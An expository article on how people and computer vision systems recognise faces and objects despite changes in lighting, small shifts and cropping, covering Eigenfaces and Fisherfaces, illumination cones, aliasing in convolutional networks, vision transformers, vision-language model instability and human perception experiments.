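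Adini and colleagues tried 107 versions of edge maps and related filters. They counted a face as missed if its two pictures differed more from each other than from a picture of even one other man. Most of the filters missed more than half the faces. The best, which responded to horizontal features, missed 20%. Eyes, eyebrows and mouths are mostly horizontal, and many of their edges come from differences in colour. The test also favoured horizontal filters because the lamp only moved from side to side. Resembling one other face was enough for a miss, but the missed faces were typically confusable with about 40% of the others.

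A filter that helped with changes of lighting could make recognition worse under other changes. When the only change was a smile, comparing the raw pixels recognised everyone, but one of the horizontal filters missed 34% of people. With a smaller change of lighting, from the left to the centre, the best filters missed 8%.

People did much better on the same collection of faces. After learning several of the men, they identified more than 97% of new upright pictures. When both the learning and the test pictures were upside down, they identified 89% under new lighting. Edge detection works equally well either way up, so Adini and colleagues took the difference as evidence that people also use some later process, probably one that draws on knowledge of faces. People also find faces hard to recognise in photographic negatives, although the edges are in the same places as in the originals, which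 again suggests a later process.

### Eigenfaces and Fisherfaces

Eigenfaces, a popular method of the 1990s, reduces each photograph to a short list of numbers and compares the lists. Each number is a weighted sum of the photograph's pixels. Principal component analysis chooses the weights so that the sums vary as much as possible across the training images. Each set has one weight per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image, and it looks like a ghostly face, which gives the method its name.

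Eigenfaces is weak under changing light because it captures variation of any kind. Suppose the training set contains the two faces in the example, each lit from the front, the left and the right. The quantity that varies most is the brightness of the left patch minus that of the right patch. For both faces, it is 0 when the lamp is in front, strongly positive when it is on the left and strongly negative when it is on the right. This number alone would give a system the lamp's position but very little information about whose face it was.

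Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1997), in *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces*, proposed using the names attached to the training images. Their method looks for the weighted sums that make this ratio as large as possible:

```
variation between different people / variation among images of the same person
```

In the two-patch example, it would choose the sum of the two patches, which changes less with the lamp's position. The sum still doesn't separate the two people completely, since the first face lit from the front gives 0.71 and the second lit from the side only 0.60. A photograph has thousands of pixels, so there are far more combinations to choose from.

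When there are more pixels than training images, some combinations of pixel values don't vary at all among the training images of each person, which makes the ratio's denominator zero. Belhumeur and colleagues therefore shortened the lists with principal component analysis before maximising the ratio. The resulting list has at most one number fewer than there are people, so at most four numbers for five people. Fisherfaces had lower error rates than Eigenfaces on 330 images with controlled lighting and on another 160 with changes of lighting and expression. The first collection contained only five people, and Belhumeur and colleagues made no claim about much larger collections.

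Some users of Eigenfaces discarded the first three numbers, hoping that these captured the variation in lighting. Belhumeur and colleagues warned that they may also carry information about identity.

### The illumination cone

The methods described so far use measurements that change little with the lighting. Another approach is to work out every image that a face can produce under different lighting and check whether the new photograph is one of them.

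Changes in lighting are fairly simple to model because light from different sources adds up. If no part of a matte face is in shadow, the brightness of each pixel depends on three numbers, which give the strength and direction of the lamp. A weighted sum of three photographs taken under suitably different lamps can then predict any other image of the face in the same pose. Belhumeur and colleagues tested a recogniser that stores three such basis images for each person and measures how closely a weighted sum of them can match a new photograph.

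The rule of three fails when there are shadows, because the max in the shading formula sets negative values to zero. But the image under two lamps is still the sum of the images under each lamp alone, and doubling a lamp's strength doubles every pixel. In the two-patch example, a lamp on the left gives (0.5, 0) and one on the right gives (0, 0.5), so both together give (0.5, 0.5). All the images that one can make by adding lamps and changing their strength form a cone in the space of images, which researchers call the illumination cone.

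*Illumination Cones for Recognition Under Variable Lighting* applies the idea to faces. It uses a few photographs to work out which way each patch of skin points, then predicts how the face would look under other lamps. The predicted images can be correct even if the recovered shape is not exact. A shallow relief under a slanting lamp can look the same as a deeper one under another lamp, but this ambiguity does not change where the shadows fall.

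A cone could in principle need a huge number of basis images. Ronen Basri and David Jacobs showed that nine are nearly enough for a convex matte object, meaning one with no hollows or protruding parts to cast shadows on the rest. They described the light arriving from all directions as a sum of patterns on a sphere, called spherical harmonics, which range from uniform light through broad gradients to fine detail. A matte patch collects light from half of all directions, so the fine detail averages out. As *Nine Points of Light* explains, the three coarsest levels contain one, three and five patterns, which makes nine. These account for about 98% or more of the image, measured by squared brightness, whatever the lighting. A face isn't quite convex, because of the nose and eye sockets, but approximations using a small number of basis images work well on faces too.

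### Why no perfect invariant exists

Cones and basis images require several photographs of each person or a model of the person's shape. A security camera may have to match a single photograph with one other, ideally using a measurement that lighting never changes. *In Search of Illumination Invariants*, by Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, proved that no useful measurement of this kind exists for matte objects in general.

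They call an illumination invariant discriminative if it gives the same result for an object under every light, but not for every image. Suppose that, for any two images, some object could have produced both under different lights. An invariant must then give the same result for both images. Since this is true of any pair, it gives the same result for all images and can't tell any two objects apart. The argument still needs a proof that such an object exists for every pair of images.

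Take one pixel with a brightness of 0.4 in the first image and 0.2 in the second, and assume that the lamp was beside the camera for the first and directly to the right for the second. A patch tilted to the right by an angle *t* has these brightnesses:

```
lamp beside the camera:  reflectance × cos t = 0.4
lamp to the right:       reflectance × sin t = 0.2
```

Dividing the second by the first gives the slope of the surface, 0.5, or a tilt of about 27°. A reflectance of about 0.45 then satisfies both lines. The same division gives a slope for every pixel, and adding up the slopes along each row gives the height of a complete surface. Any tilt up or down between the rows changes the reflectance each pixel needs, but not the slope along the row. If a reflectance comes out above 1, assuming a stronger lamp lowers it. So photographs of two different people could, in principle, show the same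 oddly shaped and oddly painted relief under two lamps.

Chen and colleagues extended the construction to almost any pair of lamp directions and showed that the surface can be chosen to cast no shadows on itself. They assumed smooth images with no completely black pixels, matte surfaces and distant point lamps. To cover light that bounces between parts of the object, they also assumed that the measurement changes continuously with the image. An earlier proof by Moses and Ullman allowed objects made of separate patches floating in space, which left open whether connected surfaces might have an invariant.

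The proof depends on allowing any surface with any pattern of paint. A relief that could produce photographs of two different people would hardly look like a head, so a system with a model of head shape can rule it out. The proof doesn't apply to systems that have several photographs of each object, and it doesn't exclude measurements that lighting seldom changes much. Chen and colleagues found that one such measurement is the direction of the brightness gradient, the direction in which brightness rises fastest at a given pixel.

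At the border between dark and light paint on a flat surface, brightness rises towards the lighter paint wherever the lamp is. On a plain coffee mug, brightness always changes around the mug, not along its height. Chen and colleagues measured how much the direction of change varies in practice by photographing 20 objects under 64 flashes and collecting more than 20 million samples. They then used these statistics to compare the faces of ten people, each under 45 lighting conditions. The table gives the percentage of errors by the angle between the lamp and the camera.

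| Method | 12° to 25° | 25° to 50° | 50° to 77° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel matching after rescaling brightness | 0 | 11.7 | 65.0 |
| Eigenfaces | 0 | 16.7 | 69.3 |
| Eigenfaces without the first three numbers | 0 | 3.3 | 57.9 |
| Three basis images per person | 0 | 1.7 | 12.9 |
| Illumination cone, without cast shadows | 0 | 0.8 | 9.3 |
| Gradient direction | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Illumination cone, with cast shadows | 0 | 0 | 0 |

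Gradient direction needed only one frontally lit photograph of each person, while the other methods used all the images taken with the lamp within 12° of the camera. The cone did best once it included cast shadows, which matter most when the lamp is far to one side. But the test had only ten people, all in a fixed pose. A passport office also can't photograph every traveller under a series of lamps.

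### What deep networks learn about light

Deep networks learn what real faces look like from photographs of very many people, and Chen and colleagues' proof does not rule out using this kind of knowledge. FaceNet, which Florian Schroff, Dmitry Kalenichenko and James Philbin of Google described in 2015, turns a photograph into 128 numbers. Training used sets of three photographs, two of one person and one of someone else, and adjusted the network until the numbers for the two photographs of the same person were closer to each other than to those for the third. When those two photographs differed in lighting, the network had to find measurements that stayed similar, without anyone specifying how light behaves. FaceNet correctly judged whether two photographs from a standard collection of news pictures showed the same person 99.63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

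News pictures are mostly well lit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs harder tests on government photographs. By 2018, when the best systems it evaluated searched a collection of 12 million people using good portraits, they missed the right person in fewer than 0.2% of searches. It attributed most of the remaining failures to ageing and injury rather than lighting. For at least a tenth of images, usually old or poor ones, the right match often came first but with a score so low that a person had to check it. Systems have also made far more errors on pictures from unattended kiosks, where the face is often tilted down or partly out of frame.

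Success with faces doesn't mean that networks have learned how light works in general. Spandan Madan and colleagues (2021), in *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting fool both CNNs and Transformers*, trained networks on half a million computer-rendered images of objects. They varied the camera and the lamps evenly, so that no view or lighting was rare in training. Then they took images that a network had classified correctly and searched nearby camera positions for errors. In more than 71% of cases, they found one after changing the camera settings by less than 3.6%. Searches over lighting succeeded less often and needed larger changes. Both kinds of search found errors within the range that the networks had trained on, so distribution shift can't explain them. But the searches don't measure how often an ordinary small change would cause an error.

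The usual remedy is data augmentation with changes of brightness, contrast and colour, which teaches a network to ignore lighting. Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, instead tried teaching a network to recognise the lighting as well as the scene. They moved a virtual camera through computer-rendered houses and recorded about 102,000 views, each under ten lighting conditions. They trained seven-eighths of the network's output to be similar for nearby views of the same place under any lighting, and the remaining eighth to be similar for images with the same lighting, even if they showed different places.

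Zhu and colleagues then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its output. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 20.2% without the lighting task to 21.7% with it. Both figures are low for ImageNet because the network had learned only from virtual houses. In the most direct test of lighting, which used photographs taken in the dark, the classifier identified 28.9% of objects from the full output, against 28.7% without the lighting task, a difference within the margin of error. It reached 29.9% using only the part of the output that encoded the scene. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the rendered lighting with simple adjustments of brightness and colour, the benefit was no larger than the variation between training runs. Such adjustments treat the picture as flat, so they can't reproduce how a moving lamp shades a solid object.

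### How people cope with changing light

People first adjust to the overall amount of light. A sunny day is about a hundred million times brighter than a starlit night, and no cell in the eye can signal such a range at once. The pupil helps only a little, since its area changes by a factor of about 16. Most of the adjustment, called light adaptation, happens in the retina. Rod cells work in dim light and cone cells in bright light, and both become less sensitive as the light grows stronger, so their limited range of signals covers the brightnesses present. Adapting to bright light takes seconds or minutes, but adapting fully to the dark can take half an hour or more. A camera adjusts its exposure for a similar reason, but an ordinary sensor covers a smaller range than the eye, and glare can leave parts of the picture plain white.

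Adaptation doesn't explain why a white page looks white in shadow. Suppose a white page with a reflectance of 0.8 lies in shade, where the light has a strength of 100, and a dark grey page with a reflectance of 0.2 lies in sunlight with a strength of 1,000. The grey page sends 200 units of light to the eye and the white page only 80, but people still see which is white. This ability to judge how light or dark a surface is despite changes in illumination is called lightness constancy.

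Comparing each page with its surroundings solves part of the problem. If both lie on a table with a reflectance of 0.4, the white page is twice as bright as the table around it and the grey page half as bright, in any light. This works only where the page and the table receive the same light, so the viewer must also notice where the shadow begins. In Edward Adelson's checkerboard illusion of 1995, which relies on this, two squares are printed in the same grey, but one looks much lighter because it appears to lie in the shadow of a cylinder. A square that reflected that much light in shadow would have to be pale, so the viewer interprets the pictured scene correctly while misjudging the ink.

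Comparing neighbouring areas doesn't work for the two patches of cheek, because they face different ways and so receive different amounts of light from the same lamp. The viewer also needs some idea of the shape of the face. According to Zhu and colleagues, a recurring theory is that the visual system estimates the light in a scene and then compensates for it.

*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. The researchers asked 864 people to arrange pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked, and compared the answers with the predictions of six networks that had the same design but different training. One was trained to infer the shape, skin, expression, pose and lighting behind each image of a computer-generated face. All six predicted people's judgements about equally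 well on ordinary frontal faces, so the researchers created pairs for which the networks' predictions differed. On computer-generated faces in varied poses, the network trained to infer shape, lighting and the other properties was one of the two best. On more realistic faces, a network trained to identify people in real photographs did best. The study also measured perceived similarity between faces rather than recognition under different lighting.

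If people estimate the light, they seem to do so only roughly. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, notes that people often fail to see large inconsistencies in shadows and reflections. A painter can therefore put a shadow on the wrong side without many viewers objecting. A rough estimate may be enough to recognise a friend by lamplight, since the viewer doesn't need to say where the lamp is.

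### Where people fail

Much of this ability depends on seeing faces the right way up. Robert Yin reported in 1969 that turning pictures upside down impaired people's memory for faces much more than their memory for houses, aeroplanes and other things usually seen upright. In 1980 Peter Thompson created the Thatcher illusion by turning the eyes and mouth upside down in a portrait of Margaret Thatcher. The altered face looks grotesque when upright, but people barely notice the change when the whole picture is upside down.

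Fukiage repeated the test with 140 faces, asking people to rate how natural each looked, and compared the ratings with 25 networks trained to generate images or video. These networks learn to remove noise from pictures, and the size of their errors is a rough measure of how unusual a picture is for them. The altered features increased these errors far more in upright faces than in inverted ones, and people's ratings showed a similar pattern. Since photographs mostly show faces upright, experience may explain much of the illusion in both people and networks.

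People are also poor at matching photographs of strangers. In 2011 Rob Jenkins and colleagues gave British participants 40 photographs of two Dutch celebrities and asked them to make one pile for each person shown. The typical participant made between seven and eight piles instead of two. Dutch participants who knew the celebrities had little difficulty. The participants who recognised 97% of Adini and colleagues' pictures had learned the faces beforehand, so they were closer to the Dutch group than to someone comparing a stranger with a passport photo.

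Lighting isn't the only cause of these errors. The Glasgow Face Matching Test uses pairs of clear frontal photographs, taken minutes apart in similar light but with different cameras. People still get about 10% of the full set wrong, and about 19% of its 40 hardest pairs. Experience of checking faces at work doesn't guarantee better results. David White and colleagues found in 2014 that Australian passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them.

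In 2018, P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues compared how well people and networks could tell whether two photographs showed the same person, using 20 difficult pairs taken with little control over lighting or expression. The score was how often a pair showing the same person would be rated higher than a pair showing two people, so guessing would give 0.5. Students had a median score of 0.68 and professional facial examiners 0.93. Of the four networks tested, one from 2015 also scored 0.68 and the best, from 2017, scored 0.96. The examiners had up to three months and could use their usual tools, whereas the network compared each pair in an instant. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best network's gave better results than averaging two examiners' ratings, because examiners and the network tended to make different mistakes.

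## Shifting and cropping the same photograph

Moving a photograph by a single pixel, which nobody would notice, can change a trained convolutional network's answer. Convolutional networks have a reputation for ignoring an object's position because they apply the same filters everywhere in the image. Fukushima claimed that shifting a pattern didn't affect the Neocognitron's final response at all. Training also seemed to guard against such changes, because developers usually give a network a different random crop of each photograph every time, so it processes the same object at many positions and sizes.

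### One-pixel shifts

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often this happens. They downloaded six networks that others had trained on ImageNet, gave each 1,000 test photographs, and made a one-pixel change to every photograph in four ways:

- They cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and then moved the square by one pixel diagonally.
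- They shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a larger black frame, and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the frame with colours blended from the photograph.
- They left the small photograph where it was and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

The table shows how often the network's first answer changed in two of the tests. Keras and PyTorch are software packages that supply ready-trained networks.

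| Network | Square moved | Photograph moved on a black frame |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6% | 18% |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 7% | 19% |

Some of these changes could come from near-ties, where a tiny difference decides between two labels. Azulay and Weiss therefore also measured how much the network's confidence in its original answer changed. For the PyTorch version of ResNet50 on the black frame, it changed by almost nine percentage points on average.

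They applied the same small change to every photograph, whereas Logan Engstrom and colleagues searched for the most damaging change to each one. Engstrom's group tried many combinations of a rotation of up to 30° and a shift of up to about a tenth of the image's width, and counted the network as right only if it got every version right. By this standard, an ordinary network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from about three-quarters to under a third. The search makes the test resemble one with adversarial examples, although a slightly tilted camera could produce much the same pictures.

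### Why discarding values matters

When an image moves by one pixel, a filter's output also moves by one pixel and its sum stays the same, so the filters don't cause the network's sensitivity to shifts. But most networks shrink their feature maps between layers to reduce computation, often by subsampling, which means keeping only every second value in each direction.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) uses a repeating row of eight values to explain the problem. Max-pooling divides the row into pairs and keeps the larger value of each. This is equivalent to taking the larger value of every two neighbours, including overlapping pairs, and then discarding every second result. The table treats the row as a loop, so the last value is next to the first.

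| Step | Original row | Row moved left by one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Larger of every two neighbours | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 |
| Every second value | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |

After the first step, the two rows are still the same except for the shift. The second step makes them different because each zero is only one position wide. It keeps both zeros in the original row and discards both in the moved row, so the next layer receives a striped pattern from the original row and a uniform one from the moved row.

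The sampling theorem, a basic result in signal processing, describes when one can discard values without losing information. Samples taken at regular intervals are enough to reconstruct a signal only if they come at least twice as often as its fastest ripple. If they come less often, the fast ripples appear in the samples as false, slower patterns, an effect called aliasing. Aliasing also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards when the camera takes too few frames per second to follow the spokes.

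Each round of subsampling makes the problem worse. After one round, the network is guaranteed to respond the same way to a shifted image only if the shift is a multiple of two pixels. After two rounds the shift has to be a multiple of four, and after five a multiple of 32. In InceptionResNetV2, which Azulay and Weiss also tested, the subsampling factor is about 60 in each direction, so only about one in 3,600 combinations of horizontal and vertical shifts is guaranteed to leave the response unchanged. Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the output of intermediate layers and found that a one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time in the early layers, and more often in deeper ones. According to *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, tolerance to changes in an object's image increases from lower to higher visual areas in the human brain, but decreased from lower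 to higher layers in 14 convolutional networks.

### Blurring and other changes to the network

The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before sampling it, which removes detail too fine for the sampling rate. Zhang added a small blur between the two steps of max-pooling. In the example, each value becomes half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. The original row then gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the moved row gives 0.75 four times. The two outputs still differ, but by 0.25 at each position instead of 1 at every second position.

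Zhang measured how often a network gave the same label to two differently shifted versions of an ImageNet photograph. For ResNet50, the strongest of three blurs raised this rate by 2.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6. The three blurs also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, although blurring removes information. The rate of matching labels rose more on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, where a strong blur increased it from 88.1% to 98.1% for a network trained without shifted copies.

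When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks with small photographs on a larger frame, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time. Blurring would be enough if the later layers only added and multiplied, but they also set low values to zero, and this can bring back the sharp detail that the blur removed. Azulay and Weiss give an example that starts with a single bright point:

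| Step | Point in the middle | Point one place to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| After blurring | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
| Every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 |
| Values below 5 set to zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 |

After the third step, both rows still add up to 8, so a network that used only the total would give the same answer for both. After the last step, the totals are 0 and 6.

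Exact invariance is possible if the network never discards values. Azulay and Weiss trained such a network on CIFAR-10, and it matched the accuracy of a similar network with subsampling, about 80%. The extra computation makes this impractical for large photographs. In 2021, Anadi Chaman and Ivan Dokmanić proposed a method that needs less computation. It compares the sets of values the network could keep and always chooses the set with the largest values. In the max-pooling example, the network could keep either 0 1 0 1 or 1 1 1 1. The method picks 1 1 1 1 wherever the row starts, so the shift does not change the result. Other designs smooth the signal around every operation that could cause aliasing.

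### Photographers' habits and training crops

Subsampling doesn't explain why networks don't learn to ignore small shifts. The random crops used in training include many pairs that differ by a one-pixel shift, so a network has many chances to learn that such shifts don't matter. But it can do well in training by learning this only for photographs like those in the training set.

People tend to photograph things in similar ways, which also made the Caltech101 test too easy. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all were centred close-ups of the dog's face. The other categories also favoured certain positions and sizes. A network trained on these pictures therefore gets few examples of terriers that appear small or off-centre.

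To test this explanation, Azulay and Weiss compared each test photograph with the ten training photographs that a network represented most similarly. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's answer for test photographs that closely resembled the training set, but it changed the answer almost 30% of the time for the least typical ones. Shifting a photograph that nearly filled the frame also changed the answer less often, about 10% of the time, than shifting one shrunk to 100 pixels, which changed it about 30% of the time in the more modern networks.

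Engstrom and colleagues had shown that adding shrunken and shifted pictures to the training set helps. In Azulay and Weiss's experiments on CIFAR-10, however, it helped mostly with the kind and range of changes used in training. A network trained on small pictures surrounded by black became more stable on such pictures, but didn't become tolerant of shifts in general.

The usual training crops also make objects look larger than they do in testing, as Hugo Touvron and colleagues pointed out in 2019. Suppose a photograph is 500 pixels square and contains a dog 200 pixels wide. In testing, developers typically shrink the photograph to 256 pixels and cut out the central 224, which leaves the dog about 102 pixels wide. In training, they cut out a random region with between 8% and 100% of the photograph's area and resize it to 224 pixels. A region with 54% of the area, the middle of that range,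 is about 367 pixels wide, so the dog ends up about 122 pixels wide. If the region has 25% of the area, the dog ends up about 179 pixels wide.

The network is therefore trained mostly on large dogs and tested on smaller ones. Touvron and colleagues found that testing at a higher resolution made up for much of the difference. A ResNet50 trained on 224-pixel crops was 77.0% accurate when tested at 224 pixels and 78.4% at 288. Briefly retraining the last layers at the new size improved accuracy further. These results show that a network can depend on the apparent size of objects even when its training included a wide range of sizes.

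### Shifts from a moving camera

The exactly invariant designs usually guarantee the same answer only for cyclic shifts, in which the column of pixels that leaves one side of the image reappears on the other. When someone turns a camera slightly, that column disappears and a new part of the scene enters on the opposite side. No design can guarantee the same answer for every such shift, because the two images contain slightly different information.

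In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated a turning camera by moving a 224-pixel window across a 256-pixel photograph. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they recorded whether any one-pixel shift changed the network's label. They also tested the list of numbers that a network computes before choosing a label, since many other systems rely on such lists. They used the list to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, and checked whether a shift changed the match.

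| System | Accuracy | Label changed | Most similar picture changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 77% | 14% | 54% |
| OpenCLIP | 69% | 15% | 43% |
| DINOv2 | 84% | 7% | 38% |
| AFC | 75% | 3% | 10% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82% | 1% | 5% |

OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, learned from about two billion captioned pictures, and DINOv2 learned from a very large collection without labels. Their results suggest that more varied training doesn't remove the problem. AFC, a convolutional network with exact invariance to cyclic shifts, was much more stable than the others but less accurate than DINOv2. OpenCLIP's accuracy figure isn't directly comparable because it comes from a different kind of classifier. The last column is also a severe test, because several of the 1,300 pictures may be almost equally similar, and then a different choice does little harm.

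The last row of the table shows Shifman and Weiss's own remedy. Before the network runs, a program scores every possible smaller window in the photograph and passes on only the highest-scoring one. If the camera moves by a pixel, the same window usually still scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. The scoring rule only has to choose consistently, not find the object, and Shifman and Weiss got good results even with a fixed set of random weights. The method needs no retraining, but it lowered DINOv2's accuracy by nearly two percentage points.

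### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Vision transformers have a similar problem for a different reason. They divide the image into a grid of patches that don't overlap and are often 16 pixels wide. If the image moves sideways by one pixel, every patch loses a column of pixels on one side and gains one on the other. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats this grid as a separate source of aliasing. Its method runs an existing network several times with the grid in different positions, lines up the outputs and averages them. The method applies to tasks where the network produces an output for each part of the image, and the repeated runs make it slower.

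*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) instead changes the design of the network. When the researchers moved a window across each photograph to imitate a turning camera, the new design was more robust than the five other transformers they tested. The plain vision transformer did worst, but for shifts of less than a pixel it did better than several designs that combine convolution with patches.

Average accuracy can hide this instability. *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021) reports that the accuracy of both convolutional networks and vision transformers hardly fell when the window moved by up to 16 pixels. This is consistent with the other results, because a shift can correct a wrong answer as well as spoil a right one. If both happen equally often, many individual answers can change while accuracy stays the same.

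Vision-language models also change their answers after small shifts. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. It answered yes, but after they moved the picture two pixels to the left, it answered no. The model's confidence changed by a large amount, so yes and no had not been almost equally likely.

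For a larger test, Rosenfeld and colleagues asked the models questions about ordinary photographs, and each question had a small set of possible answers. They moved every image sideways by up to 16 pixels, in steps of four. On average, a single shift changed 6% of the answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 7% from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 8% from GPT-4o. Because each image was shifted several times, the share of images with at least one changed answer was higher, at 17% for Qwen and Gemini and 19% for GPT-4o.

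These shifts were cyclic, so a strip cut from one edge of the picture reappeared on the opposite edge, and that unnatural strip could cause part of the effect. Trimming the edges or adding a plain border, again by up to 16 pixels, changed the answer at least once for 17% of images with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 18% with GPT-4o, about the same as the cyclic shifts did. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested these two commercial models on only 560 images, and newer models have since replaced both. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) also reports substantial instability under small shifts, crops and changes of scale, including in the newer open model Gemma 3.

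Rosenfeld and colleagues found that a model was much more likely to be right about images for which its answers stayed the same. A user could therefore ask the same question about several slightly shifted copies of an image and be suspicious if the answers differ, although each copy adds to the cost.

### The smallest crop that people can recognise

People don't notice a one-pixel shift in a whole photograph, but they can be very sensitive to cropping when only a small part of an object is visible. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest images that people could still recognise. They began with pictures of things such as an eagle, a ship and a horse, and showed them to people online.

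If at least half of the participants could name the object in a picture, the researchers made five slightly smaller images from it. Four were crops, each keeping a different corner, and the fifth showed the whole picture in less detail. They tested each version on other people and repeated the process with every image that most participants could recognise. They stopped when an image was recognisable but none of its five smaller versions was, and called that image minimal. A minimal image can be as small as 10 by 10 pixels.

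Each person could judge only one image from each original, because someone who has seen a whole eagle will recognise a piece of its wing. The study therefore needed thousands of people, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Less than Meets the Eye*.

The last reduction usually removed very little, sometimes only a short piece of outline, yet far fewer people could recognise the result. The computer models of the time recognised few of the minimal images, even after Ullman and colleagues trained them on similar ones. The models' recognition also didn't drop sharply at the last reduction. Guy Ben-Yosef and colleagues later found that people who recognise a minimal image can also point out the parts inside it, such as a horse's ear and mouth.

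Funke and colleagues confirmed that networks also show sharp drops when researchers select the crops by the network's own responses. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, had already found such crops by testing three convolutional networks on every square region of a given size in 500 ImageNet photographs. They called a region fragile if moving it by one pixel, or making it two pixels smaller, turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Changes in the two directions were about equally common.

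Almost 8% of regions a fifth as wide as the photograph's shorter side were fragile for ResNet, meaning that at least one small reduction of the region changed whether ResNet's answer was correct. Almost 2% of regions four-fifths as wide as that side were also fragile. These larger regions show nearly the whole photograph, while human minimal images only occur when very little of the object is visible.

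Srivastava and colleagues then showed people 40 pairs of crops that differed by a small reduction. The network had classified only one crop in each pair correctly. A different group of 20 people saw each version. On average, people's success rates on the two versions differed by 14.5 percentage points, while the network's confidence differed by 56. The comparison is uneven because it sets the share of people who were right against the network's confidence, and because the researchers had selected the pairs for the network's failures. They also compared the network's fragile regions with human minimal images on six of Ullman's original pictures. There were more fragile regions than human minimal images per picture (13.4 against 5.3), and their locations overlapped by less than 6%. The human minimal images centred on meaningful parts, such as the eagle's head, while the fragile regions contained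 mostly background.

One of their experiments shows why invariance to position doesn't solve the problem of cropping. They placed small objects on a black background and moved them by one pixel. In a network with small pooling regions, 75% of the moves changed the network's answer, but in one that pooled over the whole image, only 10% did. Yet when they moved a cropping window across a photograph, about 65% of the smallest image regions were still fragile in the network with the larger pooling. Moving an object on a black background leaves its pixels intact, while moving a window removes some pixels and adds others. Training on small crops reduced the number of fragile image regions but left many.

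### How people cope with size and position

People recognise a stranger after stepping back a few paces, in an example from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, but they have already seen thousands of other faces from near and far. In *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*, Han, Roig and colleagues (2020) tested how well people recognise entirely new objects when their size or position changes, using Korean letters and participants who didn't know any Korean.

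Participants saw two letters, one after the other, each for 33 milliseconds, and had to say whether the letters were the same. Guessing would be right half the time. Each letter appeared too briefly for them to move their eyes to it. The researchers measured size as the angle something takes up in the field of view, in degrees. A little finger at arm's length is about one degree wide.

Changing the size of the letter between the two displays made no significant difference. Participants were right more than 85% of the time when letters changed between half a degree and two degrees, and more than 83% of the time with a tenfold change. Native Koreans were right more than 92% of the time on the same tasks. Only ten non-Koreans and three Koreans took part, but the results agree with earlier research. *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields* describes an experiment by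 Irving Biederman and Eric Cooper in which people recognised line drawings just as quickly after seeing them at a different size. *Sensitivity to naturalistic texture relies primarily on high spatial frequencies* concludes that viewing distance does not affect how people perceive form, as long as the details stay large enough to see.

Position mattered more. After seeing a letter two degrees high in the centre of their view, participants could still recognise it well seven degrees to the side. With letters half a degree high, accuracy dropped considerably only one degree from the centre. Participants also did worse when the first letter appeared at the side and the second in the centre. Part of the reason is that the smallest letter one can read grows steadily with distance from the centre of view. But this can't be the whole reason, because Koreans, who already knew the letters, could read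 them at the furthest positions that the non-Koreans had tried, and were right more than 85% of the time.

Han and colleagues gave the same task to a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits of many sizes and positions. The network was less tolerant of changes in size than people were. Its tolerance of size didn't transfer fully to Korean letters, and its accuracy fell when the two letters differed in size. But position hardly affected it on this task, even though a one-pixel shift can affect how a network classifies a photograph. People's accuracy decreased with distance from the centre. A second network, with sharp detail only in the centre and a built-in tolerance of size, behaved more like people.

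In 2021, Ryan Blything and colleagues reached a different conclusion about people's tolerance of changes in position. They taught participants to recognise unfamiliar objects at one place in their field of view, using an eye tracker to make sure they didn't look elsewhere. Participants then recognised the objects with high accuracy up to 18 degrees away. These participants had been trained on the objects, while Han's had seen each new letter for a thirtieth of a second, which may account for much of the difference. Blything and colleagues also found that ordinary convolutional networks could recognise new objects after large shifts if they had first trained on other objects in many positions. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) likewise concludes that networks aren't invariant to position by design but can learn to be.

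Side vision is good enough for some kinds of recognition. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* describes experiments in which people concentrated on a difficult letter task in the centre of a screen. They could still tell whether a photograph at the side showed an animal, a vehicle or a face, but they had great difficulty telling whether a two-coloured disc was red on the left and green on the right or the reverse.

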